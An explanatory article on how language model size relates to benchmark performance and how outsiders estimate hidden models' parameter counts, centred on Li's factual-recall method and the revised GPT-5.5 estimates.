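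The match alone doesn't prove that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share weights, since GPT-5 also gave the same wrong answer as xAI's Grok 4 on 38% of 21 questions, which shared training data could explain. But in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes GPT-5 Pro as the GPT-5 thinking model with parallel computation at answer time, which is hard to reconcile with separate weights. GPT-5 Pro also recalled only 1.2 percentage points more of Li's facts than GPT-5, about what one would expect if both have the same stored knowledge and GPT-5 Pro spends longer retrieving it.

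### Reinforcement learning in post-training

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs with bugs, and lets it make many attempts. Software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. OpenAI says this teaches its models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. These skills make longer reasoning useful, so the gain from inference-time compute depends partly on earlier reinforcement learning.

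Mistral Large 4's coding score rose from 28% to 41% after three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Its size stayed the same, so comparing the scores before and after is close to a controlled comparison.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a much looser comparison, because they are different models and OpenAI hasn't published the size of either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 and came from a smaller model, yet outperformed it on useful tasks such as coding and search. Earlier GPT generations had each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

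According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pre-training, the first pass over huge amounts of text, as in post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. For a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, while tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the original $202 million.

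These dollar amounts are illustrative. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which it puts at roughly $500 million. It describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies between tests. The saving also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5.

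According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 mostly because doing so would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and a large supply of good tasks, and each attempt takes longer and costs more with a bigger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as a disaster. This account is plausible and fits what OpenAI released, but Epoch is inferring the company's decisions from outside.

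Post-training can also lower a score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of Li's questions correctly without extended thinking, and Opus 4.8 answered 61.9%. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals ("I don't know"), which earn no more than wrong answers. A model can therefore look less knowledgeable, or even smaller, just because its developer made it less willing to guess.

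### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs or internal values of another, the teacher. A teacher's output can contain more information than ordinary text, such as the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible next tokens or the full working behind an answer. A small student can learn a successful method from this working without having to discover it by trial and error.

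Li's results include two models of the same size. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The original Llama answered 56.8% of Li's questions correctly, the distilled version 57.2% and R1 70.3%. The distilled version thus closed less than half a point of the 13.5-point gap, and even that gain may not be due to distillation, because the distilled version used extended reasoning and the original didn't.

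DeepSeek was trying to transfer R1's reasoning, not its obscure facts, so this isn't a failure of distillation. But it suggests that a model can learn a larger model's methods without most of its factual knowledge. One method can apply to many problems, while each fact, such as the year a museum was founded, has to be stored separately.

Distillation also makes training compute harder to compare. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training text for it. If it doesn't, the small model can look very efficient because part of its ability came from the larger model's training.

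### Training text

Two models with the same design and size can also learn different things because their developers trained them on different text. Removing duplicates and spam leaves more useful material in each billion tokens. Adding more code or mathematics improves those skills but may leave less room for other subjects. The ideal experiment would be to train one design twice on different text, with the same number of tokens and the same post-training.

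Li's data allow a narrower comparison of how the same models do on facts that have more or less text written about them. For obscure institutions and places, with pages in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, the models gave the right name 29.9% of the time and the right founding year 25.9% of the time. For prominent ones, with pages in 16 or more, they gave the right name 72.8% of the time and the right year 47.3% of the time. The gap between names and years grew from 4 points to about 25. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened.

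Academic journals show the same effect. The models gave journals' correct founding years about 20 points more often than the journals' prominence on Wikipedia would predict, probably because citations constantly repeat journal names and dates. For the founding years of towns and other places, the models did 31 points worse than predicted. This is evidence about repetition more than quality, and it covers only factual recall, but it suggests that the choice of training text strongly affects what a model of a given size stores.

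Differences between whole models are harder to interpret. Llama 3 8B answered 43.8% of Li's questions correctly, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 2.5 7B answered 34.4%. Across all the open-weight models Li used, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 points, so this gap is about what a fourfold difference in size would normally produce. Training text is an obvious possible cause, but the two models also had different post-training.

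Over time, these improvements have helped reasoning much more than factual recall. Li compared open-weight models released on different dates, adjusting for size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, rose by 0.03 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The GPQA gain combines the effects of better text, distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and these data provide no good way to separate them.

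### Do larger models gain more from the same methods?

Advocates of larger models can accept this and still argue that a developer with good post-training and long reasoning should apply them to the biggest model it can afford. On this view, GPT-5 did well despite being smaller, and a larger model with the same post-training and reasoning would have done better.

tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates how performance rises with pre-training compute, using Meta's Llama 3 family of eight models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as this trend predicted. This gives some support to the view that the larger model brought the expected improvement and OpenAI had simply found a cheaper way to get more. However, the trend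 extrapolates from one company's models to another's, and it can't separate the effect of size from that of compute because both rose together in the Llama family. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it could scale up post-training properly.

The stronger claim is that a larger model gains more from the same reasoning budget, but "budget" can mean tokens or compute. A model with ten times the active parameters uses ten times the compute to write the same number of tokens, so with equal compute it can write only a tenth as many. The same applies to attempts during reinforcement learning. Any advantage for the larger model at equal token counts may therefore disappear at equal cost.

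Li's results allow a rough test because several companies offer models in different sizes, with extended thinking on or off. The companies haven't published these sizes, but they present each family as a range from small to large.

| Model, smallest first in each family | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 45.9% | 46.6% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55.5% | 56.3% | 0.8 |
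| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 76.5% | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 50.8% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.8% | 66.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 70.6% | −0.5 |

Larger models did much better in both families, but they didn't consistently gain more from thinking. OpenAI's system card describes the GPT-5 versions available to developers as thinking models, so some reasoning may have taken place even in the "without" column, and the GPT-5 rows may understate the effect of thinking. The Claude results partly reflect changes in how often the models refused to answer. Factual recall is also an unfavourable test of the claim, since reasoning can't produce a fact that the model never stored. Over 30 pairs of models, thinking raised Li's scores by an average of 2.3 points, and the benefit vanished on the most obscure questions.

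OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.5 include tests that depend more on reasoning. On FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 4.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. On BrowseComp, the gains were 6.6 and 5.7 points. Li's very rough estimates make GPT-5.5 about four times the size of GPT-5.4. If that is right, the larger model gained less from its Pro version, but it also started from higher scores, and the amount of extra computation may have differed. If 新智元's unverified claim that both models use a base from the GPT-4o era is correct, they may not differ much in size.

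Extra inference-time compute can make up for an older model. On the same tests, GPT-5.4 Pro beat the standard GPT-5.5 by 38.0% to 35.4% in mathematics and 89.3% to 84.4% in web search. But thinking did not make up for a smaller model's weaker recall of obscure facts. GPT-5 nano with thinking answered 46.6% of Li's questions correctly, almost 30 percentage points behind the full GPT-5 without thinking.

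## How well does size predict test results?

Among models whose sizes are public, larger ones usually score higher, but how much higher depends on the test. Size is a good predictor of how many obscure facts a model can recall but a mediocre predictor of its score on hard science questions. It predicts both much less well when all the models compared are very large.

### Regressions on open-weight models

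Li collected the scores that developers had published for open-weight models on four standard tests: the exam-style MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA Diamond and the factual test SimpleQA. He left out scores achieved with web search or other tools, since a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have stored it. For each test he fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the total parameter count, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as big a step as going from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

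He did the same for his own recall test, which has seven levels of difficulty. The easiest level includes facts such as the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes facts such as which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada).

The usual summary of such a fit is R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. It is 0 if size doesn't help predict the score and 1 if every model lies exactly on the line.

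| Test | Models | R² | Rough 95% range for R² | R² of the recall test on the same models | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's recall test | 93 | 0.910 | 0.87 to 0.94 | – | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.991 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | 0.47 to 0.85 | 0.886 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | 0.42 to 0.85 | 0.900 | +0.82 points |
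| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | 0.24 to 0.74 | 0.903 | +1.99 points |

The 95% ranges are a standard approximation calculated from R² and the number of models. They are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent and many are related models from the same developer. Even so, the ranges for SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond overlap, so the gap between their R² values (0.90 and 0.52) is weak evidence by itself that size predicts SimpleQA scores better. But both values come from the same 30 models, which makes the comparison more convincing because the choice of models can't explain the gap.

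Some of the difference comes from progress over time. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month, so a model would typically beat an equally large one from a year earlier by about 24 points. A line based on size alone leaves all of that progress unexplained. Scores on MMLU, which tests both knowledge and reasoning, rose more slowly.

The R² of 0.91 for the recall test is probably a best case. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six reference models of increasing capability, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a weaker reference model got them right and a stronger one got them wrong. Dropping them was reasonable because such questions are often ambiguous, but it also removed cases in which size didn't help. Li also refitted the line leaving out each model in turn, and R² barely changed, but this check doesn't address the problem because it uses the same questions.

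Li also excluded some models that refused too many questions or that later training had damaged. In a wider set of 100 open-weight models, R² is 0.815. R² on the 93 models falls to 0.83 if each wrong answer subtracts a full point and scores can go below zero. Two outside readers discovered that an earlier version of the paper described its scoring incorrectly, and Li then switched to counting correct answers. SimpleQA has none of these problems and gives a similar result, though with only ten models. The finding that recall follows size is therefore fairly solid, but the exact strength of the relation is uncertain.

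### Why the relation weakens among the largest models

Predictions for individual models can have large errors even when R² is high. The spread in scores that remains after accounting for size is √(1 − R²) of the original spread. This is 31% for SimpleQA and 69% for GPQA Diamond, so knowing a model's size narrows the uncertainty about its GPQA Diamond score by less than a third.

R² also depends on how widely the models differ in size. Li's line for the recall test is

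score in % ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

and his 90% prediction interval corresponds to about 8 points on either side of the line, or a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The table below keeps that slope and that scatter, assumes that sizes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and changes only the range.

| Range of sizes | Expected R² |
|---|---|
| 135 million to 1.6 trillion | 0.94 |
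| 160 billion to 1.6 trillion | 0.47 |
| 530 billion to 1.6 trillion | 0.17 |

In all three rows, a tenfold increase in size corresponds to 15.9 points. But over a threefold range, size can account for differences of only about 8 points, and the scatter from other causes is at least as large. Li's data show the same pattern. For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in his regression, which have between 26 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, R² drops to 0.67 although the slope is nearly unchanged. The calculation above gives about 0.74 for that range.

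When a regression covers models that range from millions to trillions of parameters, its R² mostly reflects easy comparisons. A 1-trillion-parameter model will almost certainly know more than a 1-billion-parameter one. But the regression is little help in choosing between a 700-billion-parameter model and a 1-trillion-parameter one, because it predicts scores only about 2.5 points apart.

The best models all score close to 100% on easy tests, which hides any advantage of size. Public data on the largest models are also scarce, so Li had only DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi K2 models to fit the line at 1 trillion parameters and above.

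None of these regressions isolates the effect of size. Developers that can afford a bigger model usually also use more compute and training text, and can hire more people to refine the model. The estimated effect of parameter count therefore includes the effects of all these other factors.

### Eleven large open-weight models

For each developer in Li's data, the table below shows one recent open-weight model with a listed size of roughly 200 billion parameters or more. If the developer offers the model both with and without extended thinking, the table uses the better result. The data end in June 2026, so newer models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 are missing. The scores are for factual recall, where size should help most.

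| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Score expected from size | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 754 billion | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 billion | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 402 billion | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| Jamba Large | AI21 | 398 billion | 65.5% | 57.8% |
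| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | 397 billion | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | 309 billion | 63.8% | 64.6% |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | Baidu | 300 billion | 63.6% | 53.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 230 billion | 61.8% | 56.8% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 197 billion | 60.7% | 66.0% |

The rank correlation between size and score is 0.72. It would be 1 if ranking the models by size and by score gave the same order, and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated. With eleven models, this result is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

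The correlation also depends heavily on the four largest models, which have the four highest scores. Among the other seven, which range from 197 billion to 402 billion parameters, the rank correlation is −0.07, so size doesn't help predict the score. The smallest of the seven scores highest in that group, and three models with almost exactly 400 billion parameters differ by up to 7 points.

The rank correlation also depends on which DeepSeek model is included. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and scored 74.8%, higher than every model in the table except V4 Pro. Replacing V4 Pro with V4 Flash lowers the correlation from 0.72 to 0.34.

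Some of the scatter comes from differences in how often models guess instead of declining to answer. Jamba Large and ERNIE 4.5 declined more than 60% of questions at the fifth difficulty level, while Step 3.5 Flash declined only about 10%. Refusals receive no points, so the scores of Jamba Large and ERNIE 4.5 may understate their knowledge.

Active parameter counts don't predict these scores either. The full names of two of the models include their active counts, 17 billion for Qwen3.5 and 47 billion for ERNIE 4.5. Qwen3.5 scored 11 points higher with about a third as many active parameters.

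### Why factual recall follows size

Recalling obscure facts takes up parameters because a model has to store each one separately. Li estimates that a museum's founding year could plausibly be any of about 500 years, so storing the right one takes about 9 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They trained models on controlled sets of facts, each with an entity, an attribute and a value, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." Because they knew how much information the training data contained, they could calculate how much each model had stored. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, even when they reduced the precision to 8 bits per parameter, at which point three quarters of the memory still held no facts. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter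 model could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Li reports that Morris and colleagues later estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used a different definition, meant to separate memorised text from general patterns. Under either estimate, capacity grows in proportion to the parameter count.

But these limits don't fully explain the test results. Llama 3.1 8B got only 3% of the fifth-level questions right, yet at 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for well over a billion founding years, so it is very unlikely to have run out of space for facts about museums. A more likely reason is that an obscure fact appears only a few times in ordinary training text, and small models learn less from each appearance. Li cites a study by Chang and colleagues in which 7-billion-parameter models picked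 up facts much more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones. He also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is far less efficient than the theoretical limit for a 7-billion-parameter model might suggest.

Larger models therefore reach further into obscure material. The results for four models, each roughly eight to ten times the size of the one before, show this:

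| Share correct at each level | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 87% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% | 81% | 96% |
| 4 | 5% | 26% | 57% | 89% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 22% | 64% |
| 6 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 7 (hardest) | 0% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Average | 23.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% | 68.8% |

At any one level, the gain from extra size is small at first, then large, then small again as the score nears 100%. Because scores at different levels rise fastest at different sizes, the average rises fairly steadily, by 13 to 17 points at each step. The straight line in the regression therefore comes partly from how Li spaced the questions. A test with only second-level questions would show almost no benefit from size beyond 8 billion parameters.

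For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict recall better than active parameters. Across the 41 models of this type in Li's data, R² is 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those that most tokens never use. However, the gap between the two R² values may be exaggerated, because a narrow range of parameter counts lowers R² on its own. The active counts given in the models' names range from 3 billion to 47 billion, which is much narrower than the range of totals.

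### The densing law

Factual recall may need parameters, but other abilities have been fitting into smaller and smaller models. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a model from a fixed reference series would need to reach the same test score. Its density is the effective count divided by its actual parameter count. If a 2-billion-parameter model matches the score expected of a 6-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

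To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a scaling law that estimates a reference model's loss from its size. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to the test questions. The reference models were too weak to score much above chance, so the researchers used stronger open-weight models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. A model's effective size is the size at which a reference model would have the loss that the curve matches to the model's score.

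They applied this to 29 open-weight base models, meaning models before post-training, and averaged over five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date followed an exponential trend:

ln(maximum density) = A × t + B

The maximum density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral 7B about four months later with 35% of the parameters, compared with the roughly 41% that the trend implied. Li uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, from the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

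Small models improved very fast, but the precise rate is less certain. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Their method also extends a curve based on models below 1 billion parameters to models hundreds of times larger. It assumes that every reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. A model can therefore gain density because its developer used more compute to train it, even if its design is no better.

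A rate of doubling every 3.5 months can't hold for long either. Li describes a common reading of the law in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, a tenfold gain in about three years. At the doubling rate, the gain over three years would be more than a thousandfold, and a model with about 56 million parameters would match the older one.

Li claims to have falsified the densing law, under which model density doubles every 3.5 months. He took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted their scores for recalling obscure facts to size and release date. Doubling a model's size added about 4.5 points. If the law held, scores at a fixed size should therefore have risen by 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or 1.29 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

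This is strong evidence against rapid gains in factual density, but it doesn't refute the law that Xiao and colleagues proposed. They fitted it to tests of reasoning, programming and general knowledge, not obscure facts, and never claimed that a model could store ever more facts per parameter. Li's figures show steady improvement at fixed size on the kinds of test they used, including 0.58 points a month on MMLU. Xiao and colleagues also track the best model at each date, while Li's regression tracks the average.

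Li's results also allow for some growth in factual density. The upper end of his interval, 0.33 points a month, would correspond to a doubling about every 14 months, which is much slower than the densing law predicts but would still matter over several years. If the bits-per-parameter estimates are right, any such growth must eventually stop, though small models' low scores suggest they are still far from the limit.

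A parameter count goes out of date much faster as a guide to a model's reasoning than as a guide to its knowledge. A 70-billion-parameter model from 2026 will probably reason far better than one from 2023, but it may know about the same number of obscure facts.

### The Grok models

xAI's Grok series is a useful test within one company, because its models reportedly shrank and then grew again. Unconfirmed reports put Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters and its successor Grok 4.20 at 0.5 trillion. For a sixfold reduction, Li's line implies a loss of about 12 points in factual recall.

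| Model | Reported size | Recall expected from that size | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 79.5% | 76.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | 67.1% | 69.3% |

Recall did fall by 7 points from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, and both models are within 3 points of the line. Grok 4.20 scored slightly lower even with extended thinking, at 66.5%. More cautious refusals can't explain the drop in the version without thinking, because that version guessed more than Grok 4 did. On the hardest questions, it gave a wrong answer 78% of the time, compared with 15% for Grok 4, which usually declined. The simplest explanation for the drop is that Grok 4.20 had stored fewer facts.

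The scores therefore fit the reported sizes but don't confirm them. Results scatter by 8 points on either side of the line, so a much smaller reduction in size would also fit, and a change in training text could have contributed to the difference. The scores cover only recall, so they can't show whether Grok 4.20 was the weaker model overall.

Evidence for the later models is thinner. *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites a researcher, Min Choi, who gave parameter counts of 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Choi also said that running tasks on Kimi costs about three times as much. The article reports Musk's claim that Grok 4.5 led Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, a test of long programming tasks, in July 2026. If Kimi K3 was in that ranking, Grok 4.5 beat it with about half as many parameters. Musk thought that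 the next Grok, with 2 trillion parameters, might beat Kimi too, but he said so before the model had finished its first stage of training. A newer model from the same company would probably improve even at the same size.

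## Can outsiders estimate a hidden model's size?

Outsiders can estimate the size of a closed model, but even the best-tested estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or three. They can base an estimate on the model's price and speed, the obscure facts it recalls, how well it has memorised famous texts, or technical traces in the service's responses. These methods make different assumptions, so comparing their results can sometimes reveal an error in one of them.

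### Price and speed

To produce a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory and do arithmetic with them. More parameters mean more time on expensive hardware, so a model that is both fast and cheap is probably small.

Erdil used this reasoning for his December 2024 estimate of GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for the model and delivered 100 to 150 tokens per second to each user. The earlier GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and generated at most about 55 tokens per second, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. These figures suggest that GPT-4o was the smallest of the three, but they don't show how large it was.

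For that, he used an internal Epoch AI model of running costs. It calculates how quickly and cheaply Nvidia H200 chips, at $3 per chip per hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o had to be around an eighth of GPT-4's size to comfortably deliver over 100 tokens per second and still leave OpenAI a plausible markup. An eighth of GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which he rounded to about 200 billion.

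Erdil warned that the estimate of 200 billion parameters could easily be off by a factor of two, so the true figure could be anywhere from 100 billion to 400 billion. That margin is his own judgement. He didn't report testing the method on models of known size, so the real error could be larger.

Outsiders rarely know the developer's profit margin, which is one of the main uncertainties in estimating a model's size. At $10 per million tokens, a chip that costs $3 an hour has to produce about 83 tokens per second across all users to break even. If chip costs make up only a quarter of the price, it has to produce about 333. A higher assumed margin therefore implies a smaller model.

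The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends even more on the assumed markup. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and delivered about 60 per second. Erdil thought a very well optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at that price and speed without losing money. He estimated that Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported size, because he assumed a significant markup. He also took into account that Sonnet barely slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens.

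Batching adds another unknown. A server usually answers many users at once, and one read of the parameters from memory can serve the whole batch. Larger batches lower the cost of each token but slow each user's answer. A developer can therefore sell the same model as a cheap, slow service or a fast, expensive one. This is why Erdil compared price and speed together, but still had to guess how OpenAI balanced them.

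Numerical precision and hardware can each change a size estimate by a factor of two. Suppose a server can read 32 terabytes per second from memory. A dense model with 200 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 200 GB, so the server can read it at most 160 times a second, which limits each user to about 160 tokens per second. A 400-billion-parameter model at 4 bits also takes up 200 GB and has the same limit. At 8 bits, the larger model takes up 400 GB, but it would have the same limit on a server with twice the memory speed. Li puts the combined uncertainty from hardware, batching, precision and serving software at a factor of two or more.

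The method is also better for estimating active parameters than total parameters, since active parameters determine most of the work per token. Erdil compared GPT-4o with scaled-down versions of GPT-4, presumably keeping the ratio of active to total parameters roughly fixed. If OpenAI had instead made GPT-4o much sparser, as Mistral did with Large 4, the model could have had far more total parameters at a similar speed.

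### Factual recall

Li's method uses only the model's answers, so it needs none of these commercial assumptions. If larger open-weight models correctly answer more questions about obscure facts, a closed model's score on those questions should indicate its size.

His test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82% of the questions it proposed landed in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty he requested. A model can't reliably write questions about facts it doesn't know, so he used public databases for the harder tiers. Wikidata supplied 557 questions, on facts such as museums' founding years, and publication records supplied 345 about computer scientists. The other 97 were handwritten or came from earlier versions of the test.

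A full answer to a question about a computer scientist gives the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model that gets only the subfield right earns half a point, because it could have guessed. Li left out machine-learning researchers because their work is so common in training text that models answer questions about them unusually well.

Six reference models determine the tiers, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B at the bottom to Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. A question is in tier 3, for example, if Qwen 3 32B got it right and Qwen 2.5 7B got it wrong. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own correct answers define tier 6, which inflates its score, so Li leaves that model out of his main estimates.

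He then solves the line he fitted to 93 open-weight models for size instead of score:

parameters in billions ≈ 10^((score in % − 24.2) / 15.9)

His current estimate for GPT-5.5, about 4.7 trillion parameters, corresponds to a score of about 82.6%. One more percentage point would raise the estimate by 16%, and about five more points would double it. Small changes to the questions or scoring can therefore change the estimate a lot.

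To measure the error, Li removed each open-weight model in turn, refitted the line to the others, and estimated the removed model's size from its score. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimates were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. His 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from about 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion parameters.

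Some estimates are off by much more. Models in the GLM family, from the Chinese company Z.ai, contain about as much knowledge as the line predicts for models three times their size. One version of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes out at about a tenth of its true size when it answers without extended thinking. But the method gives similar estimates for models that share weights. GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with more computation at answer time, comes out at 5.3 trillion parameters, only 13% above the standard version.

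The measured error applies to open-weight models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times that, and Li says the uncertainty at that size is greater than his interval suggests. Closed models may also differ systematically from open ones. For example, if OpenAI's training text repeats obscure facts more often than its competitors' does, GPT-5.5 would look larger than it is.

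The line is also fitted to both dense and mixture-of-experts models, and GPT-5.5 is probably a mixture-of-experts model. Fitting only the 41 mixture-of-experts models raises its estimated size from 4.7 trillion to about 5.5 trillion parameters. Li kept the combined line because the separate one was no better at recovering the sizes of known mixture-of-experts models. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the other uncertainties.

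### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside readers then corrected what they saw as its main faults and got about 1.5 trillion. Li revised the paper in response.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 28.7 trillion |
| Outside readers' correction | about 1.5 trillion | 256 billion to 8.3 trillion |
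| Revised version | about 4.7 trillion | about 1.5 to 15 trillion |

Much of the disagreement came from a scoring floor. In the first version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point. A model that guessed badly could therefore get a negative score on a hard tier. The paper said these scores stayed negative, but they were raised to zero in the published results.

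Suppose a small model answers 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier correctly, gets 150 wrong and declines 40. Its score for that tier is −70%, which the floor raises to 0. The final score is the average of seven tiers, so the floor adds 10 points to it. A large model with 80 correct and 40 wrong answers scores 20% on the same tier, so the floor doesn't change its score.

The floor thus mainly helped small models, which brought their scores closer to those of large ones and made the fitted line flatter. On a flatter line, a given rise in score corresponds to a bigger increase in size. With the original penalty and the revised questions, a tenfold increase in size adds 29.5 points without the floor but only 16.5 points with it. A model that scores 10 points higher than another would look 2.2 times as large without the floor and 4 times with it.

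Li's revised paper reports what happens to GPT-5.5 under different rules:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² on open-weight models | Prediction interval, factor each way | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | 0.910 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.935 | 2.7 | 4.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | No | 0.905 | 3.3 | 2.2 trillion |
| 1 | Yes | 0.934 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
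| 1 | No | 0.830 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | Yes | 0.920 | 3.0 | 4.4 trillion |
| 2 | No | 0.723 | 9.9 | 0.97 trillion |

The outside readers' scoring matched the method the paper described. But with a one-point penalty, removing the floor makes the line fit open-weight models noticeably worse and doubles the width of the interval. This counts against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size and 9.7 trillion as just a mistake. The readers took their result as evidence that the method was sensitive to such choices, and said they were quite uncertain about the model's real size.

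They also removed 131 questions, or 9.4% of the test, mostly because several people or places shared the name in the question. Li had already found some of these problems in an audit. For instance, "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to more than one place. Such questions are concentrated in the hard tiers, where they can make a knowledgeable model look wrong.

Removing the floor lowers the estimate for GPT-5.5 more than revising the questions does. With the original penalty throughout, revising the test but keeping the floor about halves the estimate, from 9.7 trillion parameters to 4.9 trillion. Removing the floor from the revised test then cuts it by more than two thirds, to 1.5 trillion. The revision also added a few open-weight models to the fit, so the cleaner questions may not account for all of the first drop.

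Li dropped the penalty, so scores can never fall below zero and a floor has no effect. The resulting rule fits slightly worse but has fewer adjustable settings. Li acknowledged that the penalty and floor together could inflate estimates for the largest models three- to fivefold. Dropping the penalty was sensible, though he did so after seeing what the alternatives would produce.

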